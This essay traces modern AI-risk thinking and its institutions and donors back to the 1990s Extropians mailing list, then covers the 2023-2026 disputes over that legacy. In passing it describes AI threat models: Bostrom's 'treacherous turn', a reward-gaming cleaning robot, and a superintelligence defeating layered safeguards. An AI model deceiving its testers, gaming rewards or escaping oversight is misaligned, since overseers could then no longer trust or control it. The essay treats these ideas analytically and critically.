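On 13 May 2006, ten days after the Extropy Institute announced its closure, Max More spoke at the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University, on whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom". The programme in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists eleven people giving individual talks. At least five of them (More, Drexler, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky) had spoken at the extropians' conferences or written to their mailing list.

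Overlaps like this have persuaded many writers that modern thinking about AI risk descends from the extropians. The journalist Jon Evans makes the boldest version of this claim in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (2022). He traces Bitcoin, the AI-risk movement and effective altruism, which seeks the most efficient ways to do good, to a "teenage supergenius" who joined a mailing list in the 1990s.

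Shared people, ideas and funding would each be evidence that AI-risk institutions descended from the Extropian movement, but none implies the others. People may change their minds when they change institutions. Two groups may share an idea because both got it from an older book, and donors often pay for work that began in a movement they never joined.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

The evidence that people passed from the Extropian movement into AI-risk institutions is strong. In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about why people hold mistaken beliefs, with support from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The *Timeline of the rationality community* lists the 21 contributors named on an early version of the site. Six of them appear in surviving records of the Extropians list: Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg, Finney and McCluskey. Most of the others were academics, such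 as the economist Justin Wolfers and the philosopher Guy Kahane.

Yudkowsky had come to think that people needed to reason better before they could help with Friendly AI. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an SL4 subscriber recalls failing a basic probability problem so badly that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem. In the guide's main example, 1% of women who have a routine scan have breast cancer. The scan detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it test positive. A woman who tests positive therefore has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors guessed 70% or more.

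LessWrong opened in February 2009 as a site where anyone could write and vote on posts, and its first material was Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias. It initially banned discussion of Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute, so people could come for the advice on reasoning and encounter the argument about AI later. Others came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky serialized online from 2010 to 2015. When the institute asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first heard of it, four named the novel. Evans's summary is therefore right that some people came "via Harry Potter", though their number was small.

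LessWrong's readers shared a commitment to reasoning well, but they could take part without sharing any extropian aim, such as a longer life or a smaller state. Members of the older extropian list had refused to debate whether death was bad or markets were good.

### Thiel's money and the Singularity Summits

The money came mostly from people who had not been extropians. Tyler Emerson ran the Singularity Institute from 2004 to 2009, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits his tenure with the move to the San Francisco Bay Area and the arrival of Peter Thiel as a donor. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped found the Singularity Summits and moderated the first one. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to SL4 a press release that lists Thiel's hedge fund and the Stanford Transhumanist Association among the sponsors. In 2007 Thiel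 funded a $400,000 challenge to match other people's donations, according to Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*.

The Summits became less extropian as they grew. By 2012 the speakers included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, and of the five from 2006, only Kurzweil was on the programme. The institute then sold the conference to Singularity University, a business-education company that Kurzweil had co-founded. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, explained that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the proceeds would help hire mathematicians. The institute also renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

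MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives lifetime totals as of April 2026:

| Donor | Total |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 |
| Peter McCluskey | $34,100 |

McCluskey, who had argued with More about spontaneous order in 1996, is the only one of the five from the old mailing list. Buterin has a looser connection. He made his fortune from Ethereum, a system for running the "smart contracts" that Szabo had described in *Extropy*. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, and in 2021 he led a $124 million investment in the AI company Anthropic.

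Open Philanthropy has given almost ten times as much as Thiel, but Thiel gave when the institute was small and few other rich people would consider funding it, so his gifts probably mattered more than one would guess from their share of the total.

### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg, a mathematician from New Zealand, told TIME in 2023 that for more than two decades he had put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He formed this view while working as a software engineer, after reading a book by Kurzweil. One of his bosses was Ben Goertzel, the critic of extropian politics, who was trying to build a general AI.

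Goertzel also belonged to SL4. In October 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians, in a message headed *Re: "friendly AI" research*, that he and Goertzel had been discussing Friendly AI on SL4. Goertzel expected an AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that it would happen fast, or at least that it made sense to design for that possibility.

Two years later Goertzel was co-editing a book with the working title *Real AI*, to which Yudkowsky contributed a chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). The book was eventually published as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Legg had come up with that phrase in 2002, unaware that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, and he and Goertzel popularized it. Most AI companies now use it to describe their goal.

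NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* lists Adaptive Intelligence, which it describes as a big-data company, among Legg's other employers. This was probably Adaptive A.I., where Peter Voss, a speaker at the 2007 Summit, was also trying to build general intelligence.

Legg returned to university in 2003 and wrote a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". It won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch, according to *Machine super intelligence 31st october* (2009), the announcement of his Halloween talk in London, hosted by the British transhumanists. In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, Wood (2009) counted 50 people in the audience and thought the last slide, a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, deserved the most attention.

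That year Legg met the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis at University College London, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis spoke at that summer's Summit. According to a *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg then introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, who invested. Google bought the company in 2014.

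This is the best-documented case of the old circle affecting who built advanced AI. Yudkowsky, who by then feared the technology, helped its most ambitious developers, the founders of DeepMind, find their first funding. DeepMind combined neural networks with learning by trial and error, an approach that did not come from the circle and owed little to Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI that would rewrite itself. Another *Book Review* of the same history quotes Mallaby's judgment that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But Hassabis shared that crowd's assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI, and he imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre. Mallaby traces that idea to the Manhattan Project and the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*.

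### Effective altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute

Effective altruism initially focused on global poverty rather than AI. GiveWell, founded in 2007 by two hedge-fund employees, looked for charities that saved the most lives per dollar. Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009 to persuade people to give a tenth of their income, mainly to fight global poverty. They drew on the philosopher Peter Singer, who had argued in 1972 that letting a distant child starve is as wrong as letting a nearby one drown.

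The two movements met in Oxford partly because Ord also worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which later shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ord's interest in future generations had a separate source in Derek Parfit, who had helped supervise his doctorate.

In America, people concerned about AI risk and people looking for effective charities met online. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) responded to several readers who had asked whether to donate to the Singularity Institute. Its author knew about the issue only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with the institute's president, but liked the community because many of its members thought critically about how to do the most good.

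GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was not convinced at first. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and advised against giving to it. He argued that a powerful AI could be a tool, like a map program that displays the best route but doesn't drive the car. A driver can check a route, but Vinge's old objection to confinement still applies, because people would gain little from a superintelligence if they ignored every plan they couldn't check.

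Karnofsky later changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. He led Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research, and in 2018 it promised Bostrom's institute up to about £13.4 million over three years. Moskovitz gave MIRI a further $10 million around the time of its 2025 fundraiser, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*.

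Effective altruism adopted AI risk from people who had come through the Extropians list, but it had its own founders, ethics and donors. The SL4 subscriber, who had followed the route from the Extropians to LessWrong, recalls that effective altruism "started to eat AI safety" and that accepting the label seemed natural.

### What was already in print

One argument against tracing AI-risk ideas to the extropians is that many of these ideas appeared early. Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, posted under the name lukeprog, lists arguments about dangerous AI in order of first appearance and ends in 1993, when the Extropians mailing list was about two years old. It already includes, in some form, many of the ideas that people now associate with Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

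| Idea | Earlier appearance | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people as the dominant beings | Samuel Butler, 1863 | Most writing on AI takeover |
| Machines do harm by obeying a well-meant rule | Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", 1947 | Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 |
| Rivalry between states produces one supreme machine-run authority | C. M. Cade, 1966 | Bostrom's "singleton" |
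| A machine hides its strength until it is ready | Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, 1977 | Bostrom's "treacherous turn", 2014 |
| Build the superintelligence first, then ask it about ethics | Good, 1982 | Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, 2004 |

Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. I. J. Good had considered a world where machines outlive humanity but feel nothing. He thought such a world would have zero value, but would still be better than many human societies, because most of their members had lived in misery.

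The timeline leaves out Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who may have come closest to the modern problem. In 1960 he warned in *Science* that people might be unable to interfere with a fast machine once it had started, so they should be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted.

A resemblance doesn't prove influence, though, and Muehlhauser was looking for precursors of ideas he already held. In Ryan's novel, a computer worm fakes its own death. That plot could suggest Bostrom's treacherous turn without containing his argument, which is that a hostile AI has a reason to behave well while it is weak, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that it will stay safe once it is strong.

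In the timeline, Muehlhauser also gives the extropians more credit than its end date suggests. He wrote that "hundreds of discussions" on their mailing list had produced important new ideas, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed, but he didn't say which ideas. Wei Dai, who had taken part in those discussions, doubted that tracing the ideas was worth anyone's time. Muehlhauser replied that it might reduce hero worship.

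The earlier writers lacked a group of people who would work on the problem. I. J. Good had called in 1970 for an association to study it. The first lasting one was the Singularity Institute, set up thirty years later by founders who had met through the Extropians.

### Extinction before existential risk

The ethics of extinction has an even longer independent history. In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan argues that people have imagined the end of the world for millennia but only began to think about human extinction in the Enlightenment. In a religious apocalypse, the end fulfils a moral purpose. Many people who did not believe in one still assumed that nature would never leave a possible form of life unrealized for long, so humans or something like them would reappear after dying out, or already lived elsewhere. Fossils of vanished species and the lack of any sign of life from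 other planets slowly weakened that assumption. On this account, people had been thinking about human extinction for some two centuries before the extropians.

By 1984, Parfit had supplied the central moral argument. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan had estimated that 500 trillion people were still to come if humanity lasted ten million years, so extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

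John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) added a probability argument he had developed from an idea of Brandon Carter's. Suppose it seems equally likely that there will be 200 billion humans in all or 200 trillion, and you are among the first 100 billion. If you think of yourself as a random member of the whole human race, the chance of being so early is one in two with the smaller total and one in 2,000 with the larger. The smaller total is then a thousand times more likely. Critics reply that the larger total also contains a thousand times as many people you might have been, which would cancel the effect exactly. Leslie put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 30%.

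Bostrom combined this older subject with the transhumanists' enormous posthuman future. Anyone who finds that future implausible still has Parfit's argument to answer.

### Bill Joy and the machine-learning researchers

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in April 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humanity an endangered species. He wanted people to give up some kinds of research altogether, and extropians saw him as an opponent. But he is a weak example of concern about these technologies arising independently of transhumanist futurology. By his own account, his alarm began with a conversation with Kurzweil, and he relied heavily on Moravec and Drexler, though he drew the opposite conclusion from theirs.

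In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of what became the standard AI textbook by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. Bostrom recalled in the podcast *The Scouts* that before 2015 academia had "completely ignored" the subject. The textbook is an exception, but he is right that hardly anyone in a university worked on it.

After 2015 the two traditions became hard to separate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, presented the worry as a set of ordinary engineering problems. In one example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess may learn to switch off its cameras. That example doesn't depend on a Singularity, but Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, had appeared at the 2012 Summit as a Thiel Fellow, and Paul Christiano, another co-author, had written for LessWrong.

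Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural networks, came to worry about AI risk by a different route. Legg told TIME that both had thought his forecast "pretty crazy". In 2023 they changed their minds and expected human-level AI within five to twenty years. Hinton had heard the argument for worrying long before. In an earlier exchange in Mallaby's book, Bostrom asked him why he did his research if he expected governments to use it to terrorize people, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He later became worried because of the performance of large language models, and because copies of a model can pool what each has learned, which human brains can't do.

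In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and many other machine-learning researchers signed it. Their change of view suggests that the worry would eventually have become respectable without the extropians, though perhaps too late for anyone to have already spent twenty years on the problem.

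### What the heirs kept and what they dropped

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, doubts that transhumanists ever had a single view of the future to pass on. She finds three, each relying on a different means of bringing the future about: the unlimited liberty of individuals to remake themselves, the market's power to organize knowledge, and the rational adding-up of interests over the long term. More's principles combined the first two, and Bostrom's calculation of astronomical waste is a clear case of the third. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* traces transhumanist visions from revolutionary change to the effort to preserve intelligence and civilization. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Taillandier and Duncan Bell place the extropians in a much longer history that begins around the First World War.

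Her account fits the record better than Evans's single line of descent because it explains how people could keep some extropian assumptions and abandon others. Many kept the belief that a mind is a pattern of information, which The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology treats as fundamental to transhumanism. Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ simulated people depends on this belief, but the fear of AI doesn't, since a machine that plans better than people could defeat them whether or not it is conscious.

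Yudkowsky still expected sudden change, but Christiano argued in 2018 for a weaker version, in which world output would probably double over four years before it first doubled in one, giving people some warning. Christiano's view was closer to what Hanson had told the Extropians twenty years earlier, so both sides of the later dispute had precedents on the Extropians' mailing list. Longtermists kept the vision of a cosmic future, but signing the 2023 statement on AI risk required only a concern for human survival.

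Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, sees the turn to safety as a strategy. In a working paper on effective altruism, she argues that longtermism inverted the transhumanists' optimism about technology while still promoting the same technologies. The claim about promotion is fair to DeepMind and to Bostrom, who wanted superintelligence to arrive early. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both inverted that optimism by 2002, before effective altruism existed, and Yudkowsky's old messages suggest that he changed his mind slowly and reluctantly.

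Confidence that markets and individual choice would be enough did not last. More had wanted people to judge risks for themselves, which works badly when one person's mistake can kill everyone. Bostrom and Sandberg, with the philosopher Thomas Douglas, later analysed this problem as the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten laboratories could each release a technology that is in fact disastrous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though every laboratory is careful and means well. The three suggested that people in this position should often defer to the group's judgment over their own. But this can let an overly cautious group block something good, as More believed drug regulators did every year.

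## Disputes over the extropian legacy, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 the extropians' heirs were influential enough to attract opponents. Some critics traced the companies building advanced AI back to the movement and saw this lineage as a continuation of eugenics. Investors and engineers revived the movement's optimism under a new name. The old extropians disagreed about whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

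### Bostrom's message of 1996

In January 2023, Nick Bostrom heard that someone was searching the Extropians' archive for embarrassing material, so he republished his worst message with an apology.

Bostrom had written the email in 1996, as a student, when subscribers to the Extropians mailing list were discussing how bluntly to state their opinions. He said he liked bluntness and gave as an example a sentence asserting that black people are less intelligent than white people. He thought this was true of average IQ, and added that it didn't mean he disliked black people. He warned that most people would hear hatred in the sentence, and he paraphrased what they would hear in a second sentence containing a racial slur. He was arguing that a style his fellow subscribers appreciated might fail with the public.

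In the apology he called the message disgusting and said he had apologized on the list within a day of sending it. He attributed some differences in ability to unequal access to education, food and health care. He left to others the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between racial groups, saying only that it wasn't his field. Critics replied that he had taken back the insult but not the claim. The complaint is fair, because his lack of expertise was a good reason to withdraw a claim he had once called true. Average IQ scores also rose during the twentieth century by more than the gap between black and white Americans, much too fast for genes to be the cause, so differences in environment can produce gaps of that size.

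Oxford condemned the views in the message and opened an inquiry. In August 2023 Bostrom reported on his website that the inquiry had concluded, and that the university did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, and Bostrom left Oxford. The institute's closing statement describes a long conflict with the philosophy faculty. The faculty had stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, more than two years before the message resurfaced, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The scandal can't have started the conflict, though it may have left the institute with fewer defenders.

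### The TESCREAL argument

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, helped publicize Bostrom's message. Torres was also developing a broader case with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had worked on AI ethics at Google. The two coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading mind through the universe), LessWrong-style rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (June 2023), Torres reported that the investor Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

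Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. In outline it runs:

1. The seven movements grew out of one another and share many members, so they can be treated as one bundle.
2. Transhumanism developed out of twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society.
3. The older eugenicists tried to improve populations by controlling who had children. Their successors would use genetic engineering, implants or AI, but they still want to produce superior beings.
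4. The old prejudices about race, class and disability have survived along with this aim.
5. People with these beliefs helped to found and fund the companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they expect to bring about utopia.
6. The resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while the companies use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability.
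7. Nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose. Researchers should therefore build systems for defined tasks and give up on AGI.

The claim about shared membership is largely right, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom fit nearly every letter of the acronym. The link to Huxley is weaker because the extropians took little from him except the word "transhumanism". The theologian Oliver Dürr suggests in Seen & Unseen that Max More may have strategic reasons for not crediting Huxley. But in his October 2023 essay *True Transhumanism, Part 1*, More mentions Huxley's earlier use of the word and says he arrived at the modern meaning independently.

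Even direct descent from Huxley's ideas wouldn't refute transhumanism. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were eugenicists who created much of modern statistics, but anyone who rejects a correlation still has to find something wrong with the data or the method. Likewise, the charge of eugenics has to rest on what transhumanists want now.

Most transhumanists want individuals to choose their own enhancements, and More's principles ruled out coercion. This is an important difference from forced sterilization, but individual choices can still add up to an outcome nobody chose. If nearly all parents selected embryos that would not be deaf, there would be fewer deaf people, fewer schools that taught sign language and less reason for anyone else to learn it. The people who were still deaf would be worse off, even though nobody had coerced anyone. Writers on disability still make this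 criticism. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, welcomes a new book on the legacies of eugenics in AI as a corrective to both hype and doom.

James Hughes, who had attacked the extropians' libertarianism twenty years earlier, defended transhumanism against the new critics. In June 2023, he and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh answered an early version of the argument in the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They objected that the acronym reduces a complicated set of philosophies to a single plot by Silicon Valley's elite, and they wanted the left to develop its own futurism. They made the case again in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*.

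The word "conspiracy" is unfair to Gebru and Torres, since people can share a mailing list, friends and donors without plotting anything. But Hughes is a good counterexample to the TESCREAL bundle, because he has been a transhumanist for decades and wants a strong welfare state.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, argues that the label is a poor predictor of what people will do. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop AI development, and Andreessen, who wants them to leave it alone. Torres's answer, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, is that on a map of ideologies five feet across, effective altruism and accelerationism would be about an inch apart because their supporters imagine nearly the same future. The field of AI ethics, which studies present harms such as exploited workers and biased algorithms, would be three feet away.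 Brennan and Torres can both be right, because the acronym may identify people who hope for a cosmic civilization even though it can't predict how they would vote on an AI bill.

More's October 2023 essay was aimed mainly at religious and conservative critics and doesn't mention the acronym. He complained that critics take one unrepresentative person for the whole movement, and announced a series to explain that transhumanism is neither "Singularitarianism" nor a plan to create a machine god. Years earlier, in Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, he had similarly complained that he could hardly find the transhumanists his critics described. Outsiders don't have to accept his definition, though. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls his effort to guard his version of the philosophy futile, because other transhumanists, such as Bostrom, have had more influence.

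The strongest part of the paper is its argument about testing, which doesn't depend on any of this history. An engineer can test a translation program on a large sample of sentences, but there is no comparable sample of everything a general AI might do. Developers can still test for particular dangerous abilities, much as examiners license doctors without watching them treat every disease, although an AI that passes, unlike a doctor, can be copied a million times. Yudkowsky would agree with Gebru and Torres that nobody should now be building AGI, though he reached that conclusion by taking the extropians' forecasts seriously.

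### Becker's *More Everything Forever*

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, attacked those forecasts in *More Everything Forever*, published in April 2025. He argued that the technology billionaires' hopes for superintelligence and space settlement are mostly fantasy and give them an excuse not to deal with present problems. He wrote that most of humanity's greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions".

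Becker criticized the idea that a settlement on Mars would protect humanity from extinction, a version of Moravec's argument that only an expanding civilization is safe. If an asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs hit Earth, he wrote, it would probably kill everyone on the planet, and the settlers on Mars would certainly die without supplies from Earth.

In *The penalty of Adams*, a furious review in the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, Ćirković (2026) replied that a settlement would depend on Earth only at first, and that the sooner it starts, the sooner it can become independent. He is right that Becker's comparison applies only to an early base. But such asteroids hit Earth roughly once in 100 million years. If independence took 200 years, the chance of an impact during that time would be about one in 500,000, so asteroids are not a reason to hurry. Human-made dangers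 might be a reason, if settlers could avoid taking them along.

Ćirković also accused Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI impossible while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it. The two positions are consistent if the attempt does harm even when it fails, just as a company that promised a perpetual-motion machine could ruin its investors. Becker's confidence that superintelligence is a fantasy is harder to defend, since AI already outperforms people in parts of mathematics and software.

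### Effective accelerationism

The new optimists called themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start the movement in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos and later founded a chip company called Extropic. Giulio Prisco, who had been on the old mailing list, compared e/acc to his discovery of extropy in the 1990s, when his mind "went on fire", in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. Prisco says he has since told More that he now prefers to call himself an extropian, not a transhumanist.

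Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October 2023. Its list of "patron saints" includes Hayek, Julian Simon, Kurzweil and Verdon, under his pseudonym. Much of the manifesto could have appeared in *Extropy*, but it also differs substantially from the seven principles of 1998.

| Principle | More, 1998 | The accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual Progress | Improvement without end | Andreessen: an endless upward spiral, with 50 billion people or more |
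| Self-Transformation | People improve their own minds and bodies | Andreessen: ambition and strength, but no plan to redesign the body |
| Practical Optimism | Expect good results and work for them | Much the same |
| Intelligent Technology | Overcome natural limits, including ageing | Andreessen: build AI quickly, because slowing it costs lives |
| Open Society | Rule of law and openness to criticism | Andreessen: free markets, with Hayek's case against planning |
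| Self-Direction | Freedom and personal responsibility | Andreessen: a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals" |
| Rational Thinking | Question every belief, including one's own | Andreessen: trust the scientific method and challenge experts |

Max More wanted extropians to pursue radical aims cautiously. Andreessen listed "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among what he considered enemies of progress, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His manifesto gives no method for weighing those deaths against the deaths a dangerous AI might cause. More's Proactionary Principle handled unlikely catastrophes badly, but it at least required such a comparison.

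Verdon's version differs from More's in a more basic way because it starts from a theory in physics that matter driven by a source of energy tends to organize itself into structures that absorb the energy and give it off as heat. Life and civilization do this very well, so Verdon concluded that people should follow the "will of the universe" by building larger and more intelligent civilizations that use ever more energy. Even if the physics is right, it describes what tends to happen and gives no reason to want it, just as a forest fire's efficiency at turning energy into heat is no reason to start one. More had avoided this mistake by insisting that extropy was a metaphor.

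The extropians hoped to become posthuman themselves. Memia's *Symbiotic extropianism* quotes a statement that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". On that view, e/acc could succeed even if machines replaced humanity. Yudkowsky had written something similar in 1998, before he changed his mind.

Hanson has offered a gentler argument for accepting such successors. In a passage Ćirković quotes, he wrote that future AIs will be our descendants, and that natural selection doesn't favour people who fight their own descendants for being strange. That applies to children because they carry their parents' genes, which AIs don't. Natural selection is also a poor guide to what people should want, and people who use contraception already disregard it. Ćirković adds that new forms of life needn't eliminate old ones, since bacteria flourished after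 complex cells evolved. But Neanderthals, who lived more as we do, died out while our species survived.

Vitalik Buterin, MIRI's second-largest donor, proposed a compromise in 2023 called d/acc, where the *d* stands mainly for "defensive". He wanted to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, and to be more careful with AI. The proposal is close to the differential technological development that Bostrom recommended in 2002.

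### More's brakes on the Singularity

More himself expects neither a sudden utopia nor a sudden disaster. In his June 2025 essay "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", he returned to his 1998 argument that economies and organizations adapt slowly. One of his examples was customer-management software, which works only if salespeople trust one another enough to share their leads. A more intelligent program wouldn't create that trust by itself. Two months later, in "The Non-Singular Singularity", he asked whether people could keep accelerating technical change while avoiding an intelligence explosion.

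One of his readers doubted that change was accelerating. American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985, but by only 79% over the next 35 years. A reply under the essay conceded that growth had not sped up, but pointed out that many believers in the Singularity expect a sudden break in the trend, so slow growth in the past doesn't refute them.

In his 2023 article "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", More argued that AI would threaten human existence only if eight conditions were all true. The conditions, which he borrowed from the writer Rohit Krishnan, include the AI being intelligent, uncontrollable, unique, deceptive and able to improve itself. More multiplied their probabilities. If each condition has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 0.4%.

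The futurist David Wood objected that this treats catastrophe as a single path. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) listed several ways AI could cause a disaster, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between AIs. If ten independent dangers each have a 2% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 18%. More's conditions also overlap, since an AI that is intelligent and uncontrollable is more likely to be able to deceive people. If each condition has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are met, the chance of meeting them all is 17%. Some conditions aren't needed at all, such as the AI being unique, since ten hostile superintelligences would be no safer than one.

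Wood thought regulation should let people learn from errors that cause local harm, but be stricter where an error could ruin everyone. Bostrom had made much the same point about trial and error in 2002.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the opposite case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

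1. Engineers don't write a modern AI's reasoning. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they can't read most of what the numbers mean.
2. Training selects for behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it contains energy, and people then invented sweeteners that contain almost none.
3. A superintelligence would therefore probably have strange goals that don't require living humans.
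4. It would have uses for the materials and energy that people need, and it would win any conflict over them.
5. Nobody would get a second attempt.

The first two steps describe a real difficulty, but they don't establish that a superintelligence would care nothing for people. Evolution also produced parents who love their children, which is roughly what it selected for. A machine that cared about humanity even slightly might leave people a planet to live on. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods are very unlikely to produce even that much concern, but their argument doesn't justify the certainty of their title.

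They want nations to ban advanced AI, research on better algorithms and the computing facilities that both require. Bostrom points out that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Gebru and Torres would presumably call this genetic engineering eugenics. Yudkowsky still holds the transhumanist hope of improving people, but has changed his mind about whether to improve people or machines first.

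### The debate of 9 January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky met at an online event held by Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. Prisco, who reported on it for Mindplex and said he was on the pro-AI side, felt he was watching the old mailing list again.

Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project, because companies build systems that nobody can inspect. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call it a success even if it led to a conventional war, as long as humanity survived. Prisco answered the objection about inspection by saying that people are black boxes too. That is true, but no person is powerful enough to defeat everyone else, and people have had thousands of years to learn what to expect from one another.

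Sandberg took a middle position, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the debate. He thought the danger was real but that several layers of imperfect protection might be enough. Engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because a hole in one slice is usually covered by the next. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten together miss one in a thousand if they fail independently. But if one attack in 20 exploits a weakness that all three share, at least one in 20 gets through. An intelligent opponent would look for such a weakness, so layers offer better protection against accidents than against a superintelligence trying to escape.

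Some participants preferred to think of alignment as a bargain in which humans and machines trade and make concessions. "We're all good people," said Vita-More. "We've known each other for decades. We're not aligned." Her point holds for friends of roughly equal power, but someone who wants to trade with a superintelligence needs to have something it can't simply take.

### The price of a year's delay

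In the debate, More mainly argued that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that AGI could help, an argument Yudkowsky had also made in 1999. About 170,000 people now die every day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population.

Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then mean 62 million more deaths. But if that year lowered the chance of superintelligence killing all 8.2 billion people by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives on average. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore accept the delay if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. On the total view, which also counts future people, a far smaller reduction would be enough.

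In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. How long he would have people wait depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. With his basic assumptions about lifespans and a starting risk of 20%, the best delay works out as follows:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay |
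|---|---|
| 90% | About 1.3 years |
| 30% | About 3.2 years |
| 1% | None |

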